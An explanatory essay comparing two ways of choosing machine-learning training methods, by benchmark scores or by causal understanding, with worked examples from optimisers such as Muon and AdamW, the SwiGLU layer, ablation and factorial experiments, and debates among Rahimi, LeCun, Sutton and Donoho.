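# Choosing machine learning training methods by measured outcomes or by causal understanding

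## How training methods are chosen, and what it means to understand one

A training method is any choice that shapes how a model learns from data, such as the choice of architecture, data, objective, rule for adjusting the model or schedule of adjustments. The developers of a large model make dozens of these choices before the main run begins. They can try several options and keep whichever scores best, or work out why an option works and choose on that basis. Developers still train neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all recent AI, with methods found "largely through trial and error", as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

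### A training run

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The calculation contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Training changes them little by little until the outputs are good.

The loss is the number that measures how bad the outputs are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A loss of 3 means, roughly, that the model gave the right token a chance of one in twenty. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each entry showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest one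 subtracts a small multiple of the gradient g from the weights w:

w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, the size of each update. Most large language models use a more elaborate rule, AdamW, which Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimisers, describes as the default baseline, meaning the existing method that a new one must beat. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, m for recent gradients and v for their squares, and updates by

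w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·m/(√v + ε)

Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size, so that weights whose gradients are usually large do not change too sharply. The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

The values of η, λ and ε are hyperparameters, settings that the developer fixes before training. The batch size, the number of examples used to compute each gradient, is another. The starting weights and the order of the data come from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it off. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) cites a replication in reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the choice of seed changed which methods looked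 like improvements.

A model can do well on its training data by memorising them, so developers score it on other data. They compare methods on validation data, which are not used to compute gradients. They then check the final choice on held-out data, which in the strict sense are used for neither training nor selection. A benchmark makes the comparison public. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four parts: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a scoring rule, and a leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the score is the share of digits a model gets right, now about 99.87% for the best methods.

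### Measured selection

Measured selection means choosing a method because it scored best when tried, without claiming to know why. The developer trains a model with each candidate method, scores the models and keeps the method that produced the best one. Much of the field treats the best score as sufficient justification for a new algorithm, and Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" to describe this custom.

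A comparison of AdamW with a newer optimiser, Muon, shows what the procedure involves. Most of a network's weights are in matrices. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the amounts of stretch are its singular values. AdamW handles each entry of a matrix separately. Muon splits the whole proposed update G into directions and stretches (G = UΣVᵀ, with the stretches in Σ) and sets every stretch to one, so the weights change by −ηUVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. The step is therefore as large in directions where the gradient is weak as in those where it is strong.

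Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers, including these two, on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They first tuned each optimiser separately, because a badly tuned AdamW would lose to almost any other optimiser. They varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid of values, kept the rest fixed, and accepted a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. In one small AdamW run, a longer warm-up (the opening phase, when the learning rate rises from zero) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

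Wen and colleagues then worked out how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as another optimizer, and divided that by the amount the other optimizer had used. For Muon and its relatives, the ratio was about 1.4 at the smallest model size and 1.1 at the largest. A developer of a 1.2-billion-weight model who chooses by measurement would therefore use Muon, expecting only a modest gain.

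Real projects repeat this many times. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, in a main run that used 384 graphics processors for 30 days. The team ran over 100 smaller trials during the project. Its rule, which it calls derisking, was to change the baseline only after a test showed that the change helped, and to add each successful change before testing the next.

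The score is a proxy, a quantity that developers measure in place of what they want. Hugging Face warns that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopaedia prose is easier to predict, so the model with the lower loss is not necessarily more capable. The general hazard is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it hard. For example, a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish gets short calls and unsolved problems. Such failures take several forms, and some can happen without dishonesty.

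Even a properly measured score has a narrow meaning. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it estimates the average error on fresh examples when the evaluation data are independent of the model, drawn at random from one unchanging source, and numerous enough. These conditions don't cover a different source of data or a model ten times the size.

### Causal understanding

John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) illustrates the difference between predicting a system's behavior and understanding its mechanism. A closed box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements, with a further 30% of the data held back for the final test. The winning model predicts the rotation very accurately. But if there were two such boxes, one with three gears inside and one with five,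 and both turned the wheel identically, the model would fit both, and no amount of further cranking would tell them apart.

Wentworth's test of understanding is whether a model makes predictions about the inside of the box that someone could refute by opening it, even if all its predictions about the wheel were right. This kind of understanding is useful even to a person who only cares about the wheel. Suppose somebody attaches a motor and turns the crank faster than any hand ever did, or flips a switch on the lid, never used before, that disconnects the gears. The measurements include neither event, but a person who knows the gears can say what will happen in both.

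To understand a training method causally is to have an explanation of why it works that predicts what will happen when something is changed. Researchers can test the explanation against the effects of changes that nobody had tried when it was proposed, and against what they see inside the network. Evidence from inside the network is unusually easy to get. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value of a training run, and that the equations driving it are known exactly. They see complexity as the obstacle, and a network can have a billion weights.

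### From a score to a theory

There are several degrees of understanding between a bare score and a full theory, and researchers have reached each of them with Muon. A score alone supports the narrowest prediction, that Muon will probably outperform the alternatives again at the same model size, on similar data, and with equally careful tuning.

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 160 million weights with Adam (the method AdamW is based on, which handles weight decay differently), with Muon, and with combinations of the two. The final loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. It was 3.59 when they used Muon for everything except the query and key weights, which determine which earlier words the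 network attends to. From this, a developer can predict that using Adam for those weights will barely raise the loss.

In *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025) changed the update rule itself and kept the seed and data order the same in every run. Adam reached 2.982 and Muon 2.964. Muon reached 2.950 with an added correction that rescales each step by the typical size of recent updates, much as √v does in AdamW, so the correction improved the result nearly as much as switching from Adam to Muon. Wang and colleagues found a gap between Adam and Muon about twenty times wider on a network of almost the same size, so their ablation is better evidence of where Muon helps than of how much it helps.

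A fitted law predicts results outside the conditions tried. The researcher trains models at several sizes, draws a curve through the results and extends it. If the curve relates loss to model size, data or computing power, it is called a scaling law. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits accurately before anyone could explain why they held. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon, and the extended curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. This is a definite forecast about a model they had not trained, but there is no explanation behind it, so researchers can't tell which changes in conditions would make it fail.

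Wang and colleagues proposed that Muon helps most in the weights where a network stores facts. They treat a matrix of these weights as a sum of terms, one per fact, each linking a subject ("the United Nations headquarters is located in") to its completion ("New York City"). In ordinary text a few facts appear often and most hardly ever, so the common ones dominate the gradient, and Muon's equal steps give the rare ones more influence. If this is right, the trained weights should have more even singular values under Muon, and its advantage should lie in rare facts, both of which Wang and colleagues found. The account also implies that Muon should lose much of its advantage on data where all facts are equally common.

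The evenness of Muon's updates cannot fully explain its performance. Frans and colleagues measured how even the singular values of each optimiser's updates were. SOAP's largest singular value was two to three times the average, while Muon's was close to the average, yet SOAP reached a lower loss.

The last step is a derivation from first principles. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the requirement that one update should change the output of a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs by about the same amount however wide the layer is.

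- If each input is of ordinary size, about 1, the input as a whole has length √d_in.
- Muon's update has every stretch equal to one, so in the direction that matters it returns an output of the same length, √d_in.
- Spread over d_out outputs, that comes to √(d_in/d_out) for each.
- To keep the change near 1, the learning rate must grow in proportion to √(d_out/d_in).

The rule gives a learning rate for networks that nobody has built yet. When Qiu and colleagues combined it with a weight decay rule that they checked by experiment, Muon's speedup over AdamW stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but it vanished quickly with the wrong scaling.

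This is hard to reconcile with the fitted law. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the studies in which Muon's gains shrank had set its hyperparameters poorly on the larger models. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion weights and found them within 0.003 of the best loss, but they ran that check for AdamW, not Muon. The suspicion is therefore reasonable but unproven, and neither group trained a 7-billion-weight model to check.

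Derivations can also go wrong. Muon expects a matrix, but the convolutional layers common in image recognition store their weights in a four-dimensional array. Programmers flatten the array into a matrix, which in theory spoils the geometry that justifies Muon. Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective*, worked out the correct version and tested it on two standard image benchmarks. It did no better than the shortcut, and pushing it closer to the theoretical ideal sometimes made training worse. Their algebra was correct, but it took an experiment to disprove the premise that a more exact version of Muon's update would train a better network.

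### Three positions

People disagree about how thoroughly a developer should understand a training method. Some think measured results are enough, because if a method wins under fair conditions, an explanation adds nothing that the next trial wouldn't reveal. Others want controlled experiments that change one thing at a time, so that they know which part of a method produces the gain, but they don't feel the need to find the deeper reasons. Hugging Face's team largely takes this approach. Simon and colleagues belong to a third group, which wants a mathematical theory of training that would replace much of the trial and error. Wentworth, in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), compares understanding to a capital investment because it takes a lot of effort at first, but reusing it makes that effort worthwhile.

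Much of the disagreement is about facts. Those who choose methods by benchmark scores need the differences between methods to be larger than the noise from random seeds and tuning, and they need benchmarks to stay informative after thousands of people have optimized for them. Anyone who experiments on small models relies on the results holding in large ones. Those who favor causal understanding have to explain why some methods kept working after the explanations for them turned out to be wrong, and to identify methods that theory produced and trial and error would have missed. Automated search, in which AI agents test training methods on their own, optimizes the chosen measure much harder than human researchers do. In safety work, the outcome that matters may be impossible to measure.

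## The case for choosing by measured results

In 2017, Ali Rahimi said in an award talk at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, who had spent decades developing neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. His reply defends people who keep using methods that work even when no one can yet explain why.

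### Inventions that came before their theories

LeCun agreed that understanding is valuable, but he counted inventing new methods as a separate goal. He argued that people usually build a device first and work out the theory afterwards. They had lenses and telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple problems and only take up a complicated one once it has practical importance. On that view, a field that held off using a method until it had a theory would wait a long time, because few people would be working on the theory.

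LeCun's other argument came from the history of neural networks. The loss of a neural network is non-convex. It is like a landscape with many valleys, and a procedure that always moves downhill may end up in a poor one. A convex loss has only one valley, so the same procedure provably reaches the bottom. LeCun said researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks lacked this guarantee, even though they worked well in practice. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they fell somewhere else.

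This episode is better evidence than the list of inventions, because it concerns machine learning and shows how a demand for guarantees can lead a field to neglect a useful method. But LeCun was one of the people whose work was neglected, and he gives only one cause. Slow computers and small datasets probably held neural networks back too.

Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post responding to LeCun, accepts his point for anyone with a practical goal, but argues that the well-lit part is a sensible place to start for someone who wants to understand the terrain. LeCun made a more modest claim in a February 2019 talk abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), a one-day meeting on the alchemy dispute. He called empiricism a legitimate approach, "albeit an inefficient one", and said the field should look for its own equivalent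 of thermodynamics. So he saw a use for theory, but thought nobody should give up a working method because it lacks one.

### Shared data, shared code and a common score

Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, tries to explain in *Data Science at the Singularity* why progress has been so fast when researchers choose methods by score. He credits three practices: researchers share their data, they share code that others can rerun within minutes, and they compete on a fixed task with a numerical score and a public leaderboard.

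He argues that progress slows if shared data, shared code or a shared task is missing. In the Netflix Challenge, which offered a million dollars for better predictions of customers' film choices, the entrants had common data and a common score but did not have to share code, so they could not build on one another's work. Clinical researchers often share a task and their algorithms but must keep patients' records private. Researchers who share data and code without a task have nothing to compete at. When all three are shared, everyone can build on a good result almost immediately.

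A researcher who chooses methods by measured results claims only that a certain program got a certain score on a certain public dataset, and anyone who doubts the claim can run the program. Donoho admits that he and other mathematically trained people at first found it hard to accept a science built on reruns and leaderboards, with few theorems. He observes that younger researchers have little patience for thought experiments and would rather ask, "Can't I just try this now?"

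Protein structure prediction is his example from outside computing. About every two years since 1994, entrants in a contest called CASP have tried to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for such predictions. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it as the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research.

Donoho compares fields that adopted these practices with fields that did not, but the two groups differ in other ways. He notes that industry spent billions of dollars on deep learning during the same decade, so it is hard to know how much of the progress came from sharing and competition. Still, the view has an unexpected supporter in Ben Recht, who shared the award that Rahimi was accepting in 2017. Recht (2025) credits open data, rerunnable code and competitive testing with the field's success, though he complains that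 too few people study why the practice works so well.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. He bases this conclusion on seventy years of AI research.

His first case is chess. Most researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed in 1997 when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but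 have since replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because built-in knowledge helps at first. Computing power changes little during the few years a project lasts, so human insight looks like the best way to improve. Over a longer period, computation gets much cheaper and general methods improve with it, while specialised methods level off and may even hinder progress.

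Sutton's essay supports choosing by measured results only in part. He criticizes reliance on knowledge about the task, such as what makes a strong position in chess, which is different from knowledge of why a training method works. A researcher could agree with the whole essay and still want to know why search and learning improve with computation. The essay does give a reason to distrust intuition, because experts in four areas were confident about what a good system would look like and results proved them wrong.

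Donoho disputes the essay on different grounds, saying that it leaves out ideas that made existing computers far more useful, such as the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. The transform cuts the work for n measurements from about n² steps to about n log n, so a million measurements take roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Donoho doubts that people would have kept paying for faster chips if such ideas hadn't made the chips worth buying.

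### A success without an explanation

The feed-forward layer in today's language models is one of the clearest successes of measured selection. Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from other words, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. If x is the list of numbers that represents one position, the older feed-forward layer computes

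FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁)W₂

The matrix W₁ expands x into a longer list, the maximum replaces negative entries with zero (a step called ReLU), and W₂ shrinks the list back to its original length.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first half of this layer with a gated linear unit, which other researchers had introduced a few years earlier. It computes two lists from x and multiplies them entry by entry. In the version called SwiGLU,

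FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, with Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where ⊗ stands for the entry-by-entry product. One list works as a set of valves for the other. If an entry of xW is 4, Swish turns it into about 3.93, and the matching entry of xV passes through enlarged. If it is −4, Swish gives about −0.07 and almost nothing gets through.

The gated layer has three matrices and the old one has two, so it might have performed better just because it was bigger. Shazeer therefore cut the length of the inner list by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. With 768 numbers in x, both versions have 4,718,592 weights per layer. He trained a model with each type of layer to fill in missing stretches of text, and measured the loss on held-out data. He also did four shorter training runs of each design to see how much the results varied. GELU, in the table, is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

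| Feed-forward layer | Loss after 65,536 steps (variation between runs) | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| Original gated linear unit | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Gate with no curve (bilinear) | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| Gate with ReLU (ReGLU) | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
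| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

SwiGLU lowered the final loss by 0.041, so the model gave the right token about 4% more probability on a typical guess. In the short runs the gap was 0.053, several times the variation between runs, so differences between random seeds are unlikely to explain it. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 72.76 to 74.56. But on SQuAD, a reading test, the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 83.18% to 83.42%, which could be noise.

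The table also shows roughly where the gain comes from. Changing the curve without adding a gate made no improvement in the full-length runs. Adding a gate with no curve brought the loss down to 1.648, which is about 70% of the total gain. The multiplication therefore matters more than the choice of curve. Shazeer offered no theory of why multiplication helps, and the paper ends, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence," but a reader can learn which part matters more from the measurements alone.

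Other developers adopted the layer anyway. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), it went into the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of models. Raschka's survey of open models, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated April 2026), lists the replacement of GELU by SwiGLU among the minor architectural refinements since 2019. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated layer in modern language models, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the users. Google's Gemma uses the GELU version instead, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), and Shazeer's results give no reason to prefer either one. Researchers also use SwiGLU by default when they are studying something else, as in all three model sizes in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond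 Sphere Optimization?* (November 2026).

Wide use is weaker evidence than it looks, because a team that copies a working design may never have tested the alternatives. But it does show that developers of very expensive models were willing to rely on a method that came with no explanation.

Explanations came later, and some fit the data badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes SwiGLU's advantage to the gate, which lets the network suppress or amplify individual entries, and to the smoothness of Swish, which avoids the flat region where ReLU passes no gradient. Smoothness can't be the main reason, because in Shazeer's full-length runs Swish without a gate did slightly worse than ReLU, and the gate with ReLU beat every ungated layer despite the flat region.

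Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a more careful account in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, while noting that the reasons for the advantage have remained unclear. They analysed two-layer networks in an idealised setting where training speed depends only on the condition number, the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions in which the network learns. The number of training steps needed grows in proportion to this ratio. For n random examples of d numbers each, the condition number grows like n/d without a gate and like n/d² with one, so the gated network should learn faster. In their experiments, gating hardly changed the gap between training loss and test loss, which suggests that its benefit is mostly speed. Even this partial theory came six years after the layer, and LeCun would have expected the theory to come second.

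### Why trying things is efficient

Shazeer's experiment took little computing time for what it found. Each training step took about 0.15 seconds on a 32-core cluster of Google's AI chips, so a full-length run took about 22 hours. One cluster could train all eight designs in just over a week, and eight clusters could do it in a day, because the runs don't depend on each other. Theoretical work is harder to divide up, and it is hard to predict when it will finish. Trials also need so little judgement that AI agents can now run such searches by themselves.

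Measurement can also settle disputes between people who can't persuade each other. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that predictive benchmarks began as a tool for making funding decisions. An official who can't judge between two theories of language can still see which program makes fewer errors. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sums up the rule for training as "Anything goes on the training set"; the models are then ranked on the test set. Competitors don't have to justify their methods, so a good method with a bad rationale, or with none, can still win. However, the difference in scores has to be larger than the noise. Donoho warns that some contests are so close that a random collection of tweaks could come first.

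The same freedom lets people find methods they would not have derived. Shazeer combined an existing gating mechanism with each of the familiar activation functions and tested them all. Nobody had a theory that predicted which would work best.

### Propellers and wings

Engineers were choosing designs by measured results long before machine learning existed. During the First World War, aircraft designers needed good propellers but had no theory complete enough to design them. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel at Stanford from 1916 to 1926. They designed the propellers in families, varying the twist of the blades and other features of their shape, and tested them at different air and rotation speeds. Engineers used the resulting large catalogue of data for years to match propellers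 to engines and airframes.

The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti made these tests a well-known case study of parameter variation. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) also recalls supersonic wind-tunnel tests from the late 1940s that showed him the risk of trusting a calculation too soon. Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had calculated that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were further forward. Vincenti's team built one wing with its thickest part 20% of the way back and another with it at 50%. The wing with its thickest part further forward had more drag, the opposite of what Puckett's result implied.

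### Explaining and extending a success

Critics of measured selection object that a developer who doesn't know why SwiGLU works can't tell where it will stop working or how to improve on it. Supporters usually reply that developers can learn both by measuring more.

Measured results have a good record of helping people extend a success. Durand and Lesley's catalogue became more useful in the 1930s, when aircraft makers learned to change the angle of propeller blades during flight. The Society for the History of Technology reports that Vincenti saw a similar pattern in the Britannia Bridge, a nineteenth-century railway bridge built from iron tubes. He held that its builders gained practical knowledge, distinct from scientific theory, that later helped engineers design all-metal aircraft. Gating has also spread by trial, and Lyu and colleagues cite similar gains from adding it to attention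 layers.

More measurement can also help explain a result. The Swish gate keeps growing as its input grows, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests whether this matters by comparing SwiGLU with a closed-tail gate in models with the same number of weights. Vincenti's team also found an explanation by measuring. Puckett's calculation ignored friction, which is much greater where the air flows turbulently over a wing than where it flows smoothly. The team coated both wings with a glycerine mixture, which dries faster under turbulent air, and ran the wind tunnel. Then they dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck to the parts that were still wet. About a quarter of the first wing had smooth flow, compared with three quarters of the second, so the first wing's shape had increased friction while reducing the drag that Puckett calculated.

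But they could not have learned this from drag readings alone. They knew what to look for because they already had a theory of how air behaves close to a surface, and they measured something inside the process as well as its outcome. Anyone who gives this reply has therefore conceded a good deal to people who want causal understanding.

Choosing by measured results also assumes that someone can afford the next trial. Durand and Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel, and their catalogue was useful only if the results held for real aircraft. They could check this, and in 1926 they published a comparison of their wind-tunnel results with flight tests of similar propellers. The developer of a very large language model, however, may have the budget for only one full-size run.

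## The case for simple controlled experiments

A developer who can do only one full-size run has to learn as much as possible from smaller ones. Rahimi and Recht gave their 2017 talk on alchemy because they thought researchers ran experiments mainly to get better scores and so learned too little from them.

They meant the comparison to alchemy partly as praise. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi credited alchemists with inventing metallurgy, medicines, dyes and glass-making, though they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that govern health care and people's participation in civil debate.

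### Better experiments before more theory

LeCun took the talk as a complaint about missing theory. A week later, Rahimi and Recht replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the most important part of rigour is "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They were unhappy that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something works. They wanted researchers to work like experimental physicists, who use controlled experiments to explain the puzzling behaviour of complex systems. They did not ask anyone to invent less, but they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

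In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches speed up research and fix immediate problems. His concern was teaching, because experts such as LeCun have built their intuitions through many experiments, while newcomers see only whole models that seem to work by magic. He argued that simple experiments and theorems about small building blocks would pass on the experts' knowledge.

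One of the talk's examples shows the value of tracing a cause. Rahimi and Recht had blamed the instability of gradient descent for a failure that followed a change in how software rounded numbers. A colleague found that the real cause was the effect of rounding on Adam's running average of squared gradients. At each step, this average should keep 99.9% of its old value and take the rest from the new squared gradient. The software had rounded 0.999 to 1, so the average took in nothing from new gradients and the program divided by zero. In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht concede that this was an ordinary software bug.

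### What an ablation can identify

In a follow-up proposal, Rahimi and colleagues recommended deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time and running sanity tests on the results. Deleting a part in this way, called ablation, is an intervention because the researcher decides whether the part is present and keeps the rest the same. Comparing published models that have gated layers with published models that lack them would be much less informative, because those models also differ in data, size and training time.

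*Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens ablations to lesion studies in neuroscience, where the loss of an ability after damage to a brain region suggests that the region was involved. The comparison fits experiments in which a researcher disables part of a finished network by replacing its output with zeros or an average value. Training a new network without the part is a different experiment, as *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) warns. The rest of a finished network has adapted to the part, so disabling it may greatly reduce performance even if a network trained without it would have done just as well. A developer choosing a training method needs the second kind of experiment, which requires a full training run for each part tested.

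Even then, the ablation only measures the effect of replacing one part of one recipe with one substitute, at one model size and on one score. It doesn't explain the effect, and if the researcher tuned only one of the two versions, the tuning may account for the difference. Rahimi and Recht pointed out that the choice of architecture can also bias a comparison, because practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or Adam can train them. A faster optimiser may therefore do worse on an architecture chosen to suit a slower one.

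It is also hard to keep everything else the same. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that removed some position-related terms from a network's attention layers. The networks with and without these terms used the same random seed but drew random numbers in a different order, so 53 of their 140 shared weight arrays started with different values. The removal seemed to greatly change how much one treatment of the data helped compared with another (an estimated effect of −0.69). When the researchers gave the shared weights the same starting values in both networks, the estimate became +0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The reduced network still performed worse overall.

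### Parts that depend on each other

Removing parts one at a time can also mislead developers about how much each part contributes. Suppose a baseline scores 70 on a benchmark and a developer is considering two changes, A and B.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 71 |
| With A | 72 | 76 |

Removing A from the full recipe lowers the score from 76 to 71, and removing B lowers it to 72. In this ablation, A contributes 5 points and B contributes 4, for a total of 9, although together they add only 6 to the baseline. Added alone to the baseline, A contributes 2 points and B contributes 1, for a total of only 3. All of these measurements are correct. The totals differ because each change is worth 3 points more when the other is present, which statisticians call an interaction. Summing the losses from removal counts those 3 points twice, while summing the gains from adding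 each change alone leaves them out.

A full factorial design tests every combination. If a is 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, and b does the same for B, the four scores fit

score = 70 + 2a + b + 3ab

The last term is the interaction. Averaged over runs with and without the other change, A adds 3.5 points and B adds 2.5, which sum to 6. To test every combination of two changes, the developer only needs to add a baseline run to the ablation. With five changes there are 32 combinations, and removing one change at a time covers six of them.

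Interactions take more runs to establish than simple differences because they are calculated from four noisy scores instead of two. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the interaction has a standard error of 2 points. A single set of four runs would therefore not be enough to show that a 3-point interaction is real.

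Changes can also overlap, so that each helps less when the other is present. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training models on maths problems. One program generated the model's answers and another updated its weights, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The updates depend on the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches matter. Calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the projected ceiling on the share of problems solved from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing this fix from the finished recipe hardly changed the result. Khatri and colleagues note that the fix gives large gains with older loss functions, which are prone to numerical instability, and the finished recipe used a newer one. They kept the fix, which a developer relying on the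 removal test alone would have dropped, and it proved useful again on a larger model.

### Testing five changes together

The number of combinations doubles with each added change, so researchers often run only a balanced selection of them, called a fractional factorial design. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used this design to test five changes to a language model of about 51 million weights, running 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each.

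| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (many small feed-forward blocks, only a few of which process each token) | −0.098 |
| Muon instead of AdamW | −0.051 |
| Hybrid (a running memory replaces most attention layers) | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation (more rescaling of signals inside the network) | −0.019 |
| Gate on the output of attention | +0.002 |

The margin of error is about 0.004, so the first four changes helped. But the models with experts had about three times as many weights in total, and the extra capacity may explain part of their gain. Adding the gate to the plain baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 in a single run, so a developer testing one change at a time might well have adopted it. Across the combinations, however, the gate had no measurable effect on average. Sengupta had narrowed the feed-forward layers to compensate for the gate, so a gate added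 without that narrowing might still help.

The design also estimates how each pair of changes interacts. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid layers and 0.038 with them, so the benefits of the two changes partly overlap. These figures assume that any three-way interaction among the other changes is negligible, because the 16 combinations that Sengupta ran can't distinguish it from the interaction between Muon and the hybrid. Statisticians call this aliasing. To separate the two interactions, Sengupta would have to run some of the missing combinations, since more seeds would only repeat the same 16.

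Data sources can also interact. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a model to small training runs on mixtures of 17 sources, and the model kept 63 of the 136 possible pairwise interactions. A source that looks weak alone may therefore be valuable in a mixture.

Sengupta's study also shows why Rahimi wanted sanity tests. During development, a software bug let the network use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict. The loss became so low that a leaderboard would have ranked the faulty version first. Tests on narrower networks had missed the bug. Sengupta found it by changing later tokens in the input to a full-width network and checking whether earlier outputs changed.

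### Exploratory and confirmatory research

A well-designed experiment can still mislead if the researcher chooses the hypothesis after seeing the result. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exploratory research, which is an open-ended search for patterns and ideas, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis with a design fixed in advance. The paper argues that most empirical work in machine learning is exploratory but looks confirmatory. Researchers try variants of a new method, compare the best one with older methods, and often add a test of statistical significance.

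Trying many variants largely invalidates the test. If a researcher tries 20 useless variants and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Herrmann and colleagues don't think more significance tests would solve the problem, because the tests assume random samples from a defined population, and nobody has defined the population that benchmark datasets come from.

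Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, metric and way of combining results. They therefore want more neutral comparisons, in which people compare existing methods that they know equally well, under rules fixed beforehand. They also want more replications and more exploratory work aimed at understanding. Reviewers often reject such work because it neither improves a score nor proves a theorem.

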